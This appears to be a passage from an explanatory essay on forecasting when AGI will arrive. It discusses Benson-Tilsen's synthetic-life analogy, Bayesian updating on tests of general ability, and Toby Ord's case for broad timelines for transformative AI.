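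In 2026 Benson-Tilsen used an analogy to explain why visible progress is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. In the analogy, scientists want to build a bacterium from scratch, copying very little from the design of natural bacteria. It must be able to grow, divide, repair itself, avoid predators and evolve.

Researchers could make a great deal of progress and still be far from the goal. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesized genome into a cell, and in 2016 it made a version with the smallest genome of any organism that can reproduce by itself. The cells are alive, but the researchers copied the genes from nature, so the result doesn't show that they could design such genes themselves. Benson-Tilsen thinks that, similarly, a language model's ability to write working programs is real but is a poor guide to whether its makers understand how to build a mind.

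Or someone might invent a fatty molecule that forms droplets, which clump together and split. On video this would look much more like life than anything before it. It would surely be some progress, but nobody could say whether it was a tenth of the way or a thousandth, because nobody knows how much work is left.

The analogy shows that progress can be rapid and impressive while the goal is still distant. It doesn't show that AI is in that position, and Benson-Tilsen himself says the analogy is far from perfect. One important difference favours Demski, because AI companies already use their models to build the next ones, whereas a half-finished synthetic cell can't help biologists design the other half.

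The analogy also suggests how sceptics can seem to move the goalposts without being dishonest. Suppose someone presses a sceptic to name the least impressive thing that synthetic life won't do next year, and the sceptic says it won't digest fructose. A few months later, a laboratory announces a blob of oil containing enzymes that process fructose, and the sceptic looks dishonest for being unmoved. But digesting fructose is only one of the many things a living cell can do, and it was a sensible test as long as the easiest way to pass was to build something like a cell.

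Sceptics can fairly use this defence once or twice. But if they use it every time, no achievement could count against their claim that AI lacks general intelligence, so we can't use the claim to predict what AI will do.

Probabilities offer a way between giving in at the first success and never giving in. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system has the general ability in question. A test comes along that the system would pass 90 percent of the time if it had the ability and 30 percent of the time if it didn't. After a pass, the chance that it has the ability is

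(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 percent

After the first pass, the sceptic can still say that the system probably lacks the ability, but with less confidence than before. A pass on a second test of equal quality raises the sceptic's probability that the system has the ability to 69 percent, and a pass on a third raises it to 87 percent, as long as the tests are independent. Three similar tests provide weaker evidence, because one trick may pass them all. Someone who thinks a pass is equally likely whether or not the system has the ability learns nothing from it, and should say so before the test.

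Benson-Tilsen named achievements in advance in 2023, so his view can be tested, though he left himself some room to dispute a success. He also has a case for revising tests. When AI does something that seemed to need general intelligence, he says, we should become more willing to call the AI general but less sure that the task needed it. Both changes are reasonable, and the calculation above can include the second by raising the 30 percent for later tests of the same kind.

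All three forecasters in Habryka's dialogue also said they would expect AGI substantially sooner if AI became much better at transferring what it learns, for instance if it could train on one genre of video game and then quickly pick up another. The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, are close enough to that experiment that anyone who accepted this reasoning in 2023 should now expect AGI somewhat earlier.

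### Planning around an uncertain date

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who works on existential risk, recommends that most people hold broad timelines, meaning a probability distribution that covers both short and long timelines, instead of arguing for one or the other. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from about 3 to 100 years.

His first reason is that well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong, even those with an equally good record. His second is that forecasters are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but in a 2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his 80 percent range stretched from 2027 to after 2050, with a median of 2030. He thought 2028 was the single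 most likely year, yet he gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would exist by then.

Ord also doubts that current trends can be used to predict when AGI will arrive. AI keeps mastering one benchmark after another, but there may be one more layer of ability left to master, or ten. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computers at the recent rate. The biggest recent gains came on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which lets an AI learn by trial and error. To learn to run a profitable café this way, an AI would first have to run a great many cafés at a loss.

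For planning, he prefers a useful definition to an exact one. People can prepare for transformative AI without knowing exactly where it begins. He defines it roughly as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this definition because most work on making AI safe has to be finished by the time such AI exists.

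One reader objected that people might argue for years about whether AI was able to take over, and that the milestones Ord uses could come at very different times. Ord agreed that the milestones are vague, but said he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. If a planner had a forecast of when AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs, for example, they would still have to forecast how that date relates to the danger. The date would also depend heavily on the last few jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans whatever AI can do.

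This is a good defence of vagueness in a plan, but it doesn't help with the scoring problem. It also means that Ord's range may be wide partly because the definition is vague, as well as because the future is uncertain. A forecaster could reduce the uncertainty that comes from the definition by giving separate dates for takeover and for faster science.

Ord's timelines for transformative AI are broad, with about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, which is roughly how long a book takes to write, publish and have an effect. So a book on the subject keeps about 80 percent of the value it would have with no deadline. He thinks people who worry about AI give too little attention to slow projects like this, and governments give too little to the chance that AI will arrive early. Another reader agreed about the uncertainty but thought most people should still prepare for early arrival,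 because it is more dangerous and because work done for it tends to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work done for late arrival would if AI came early.
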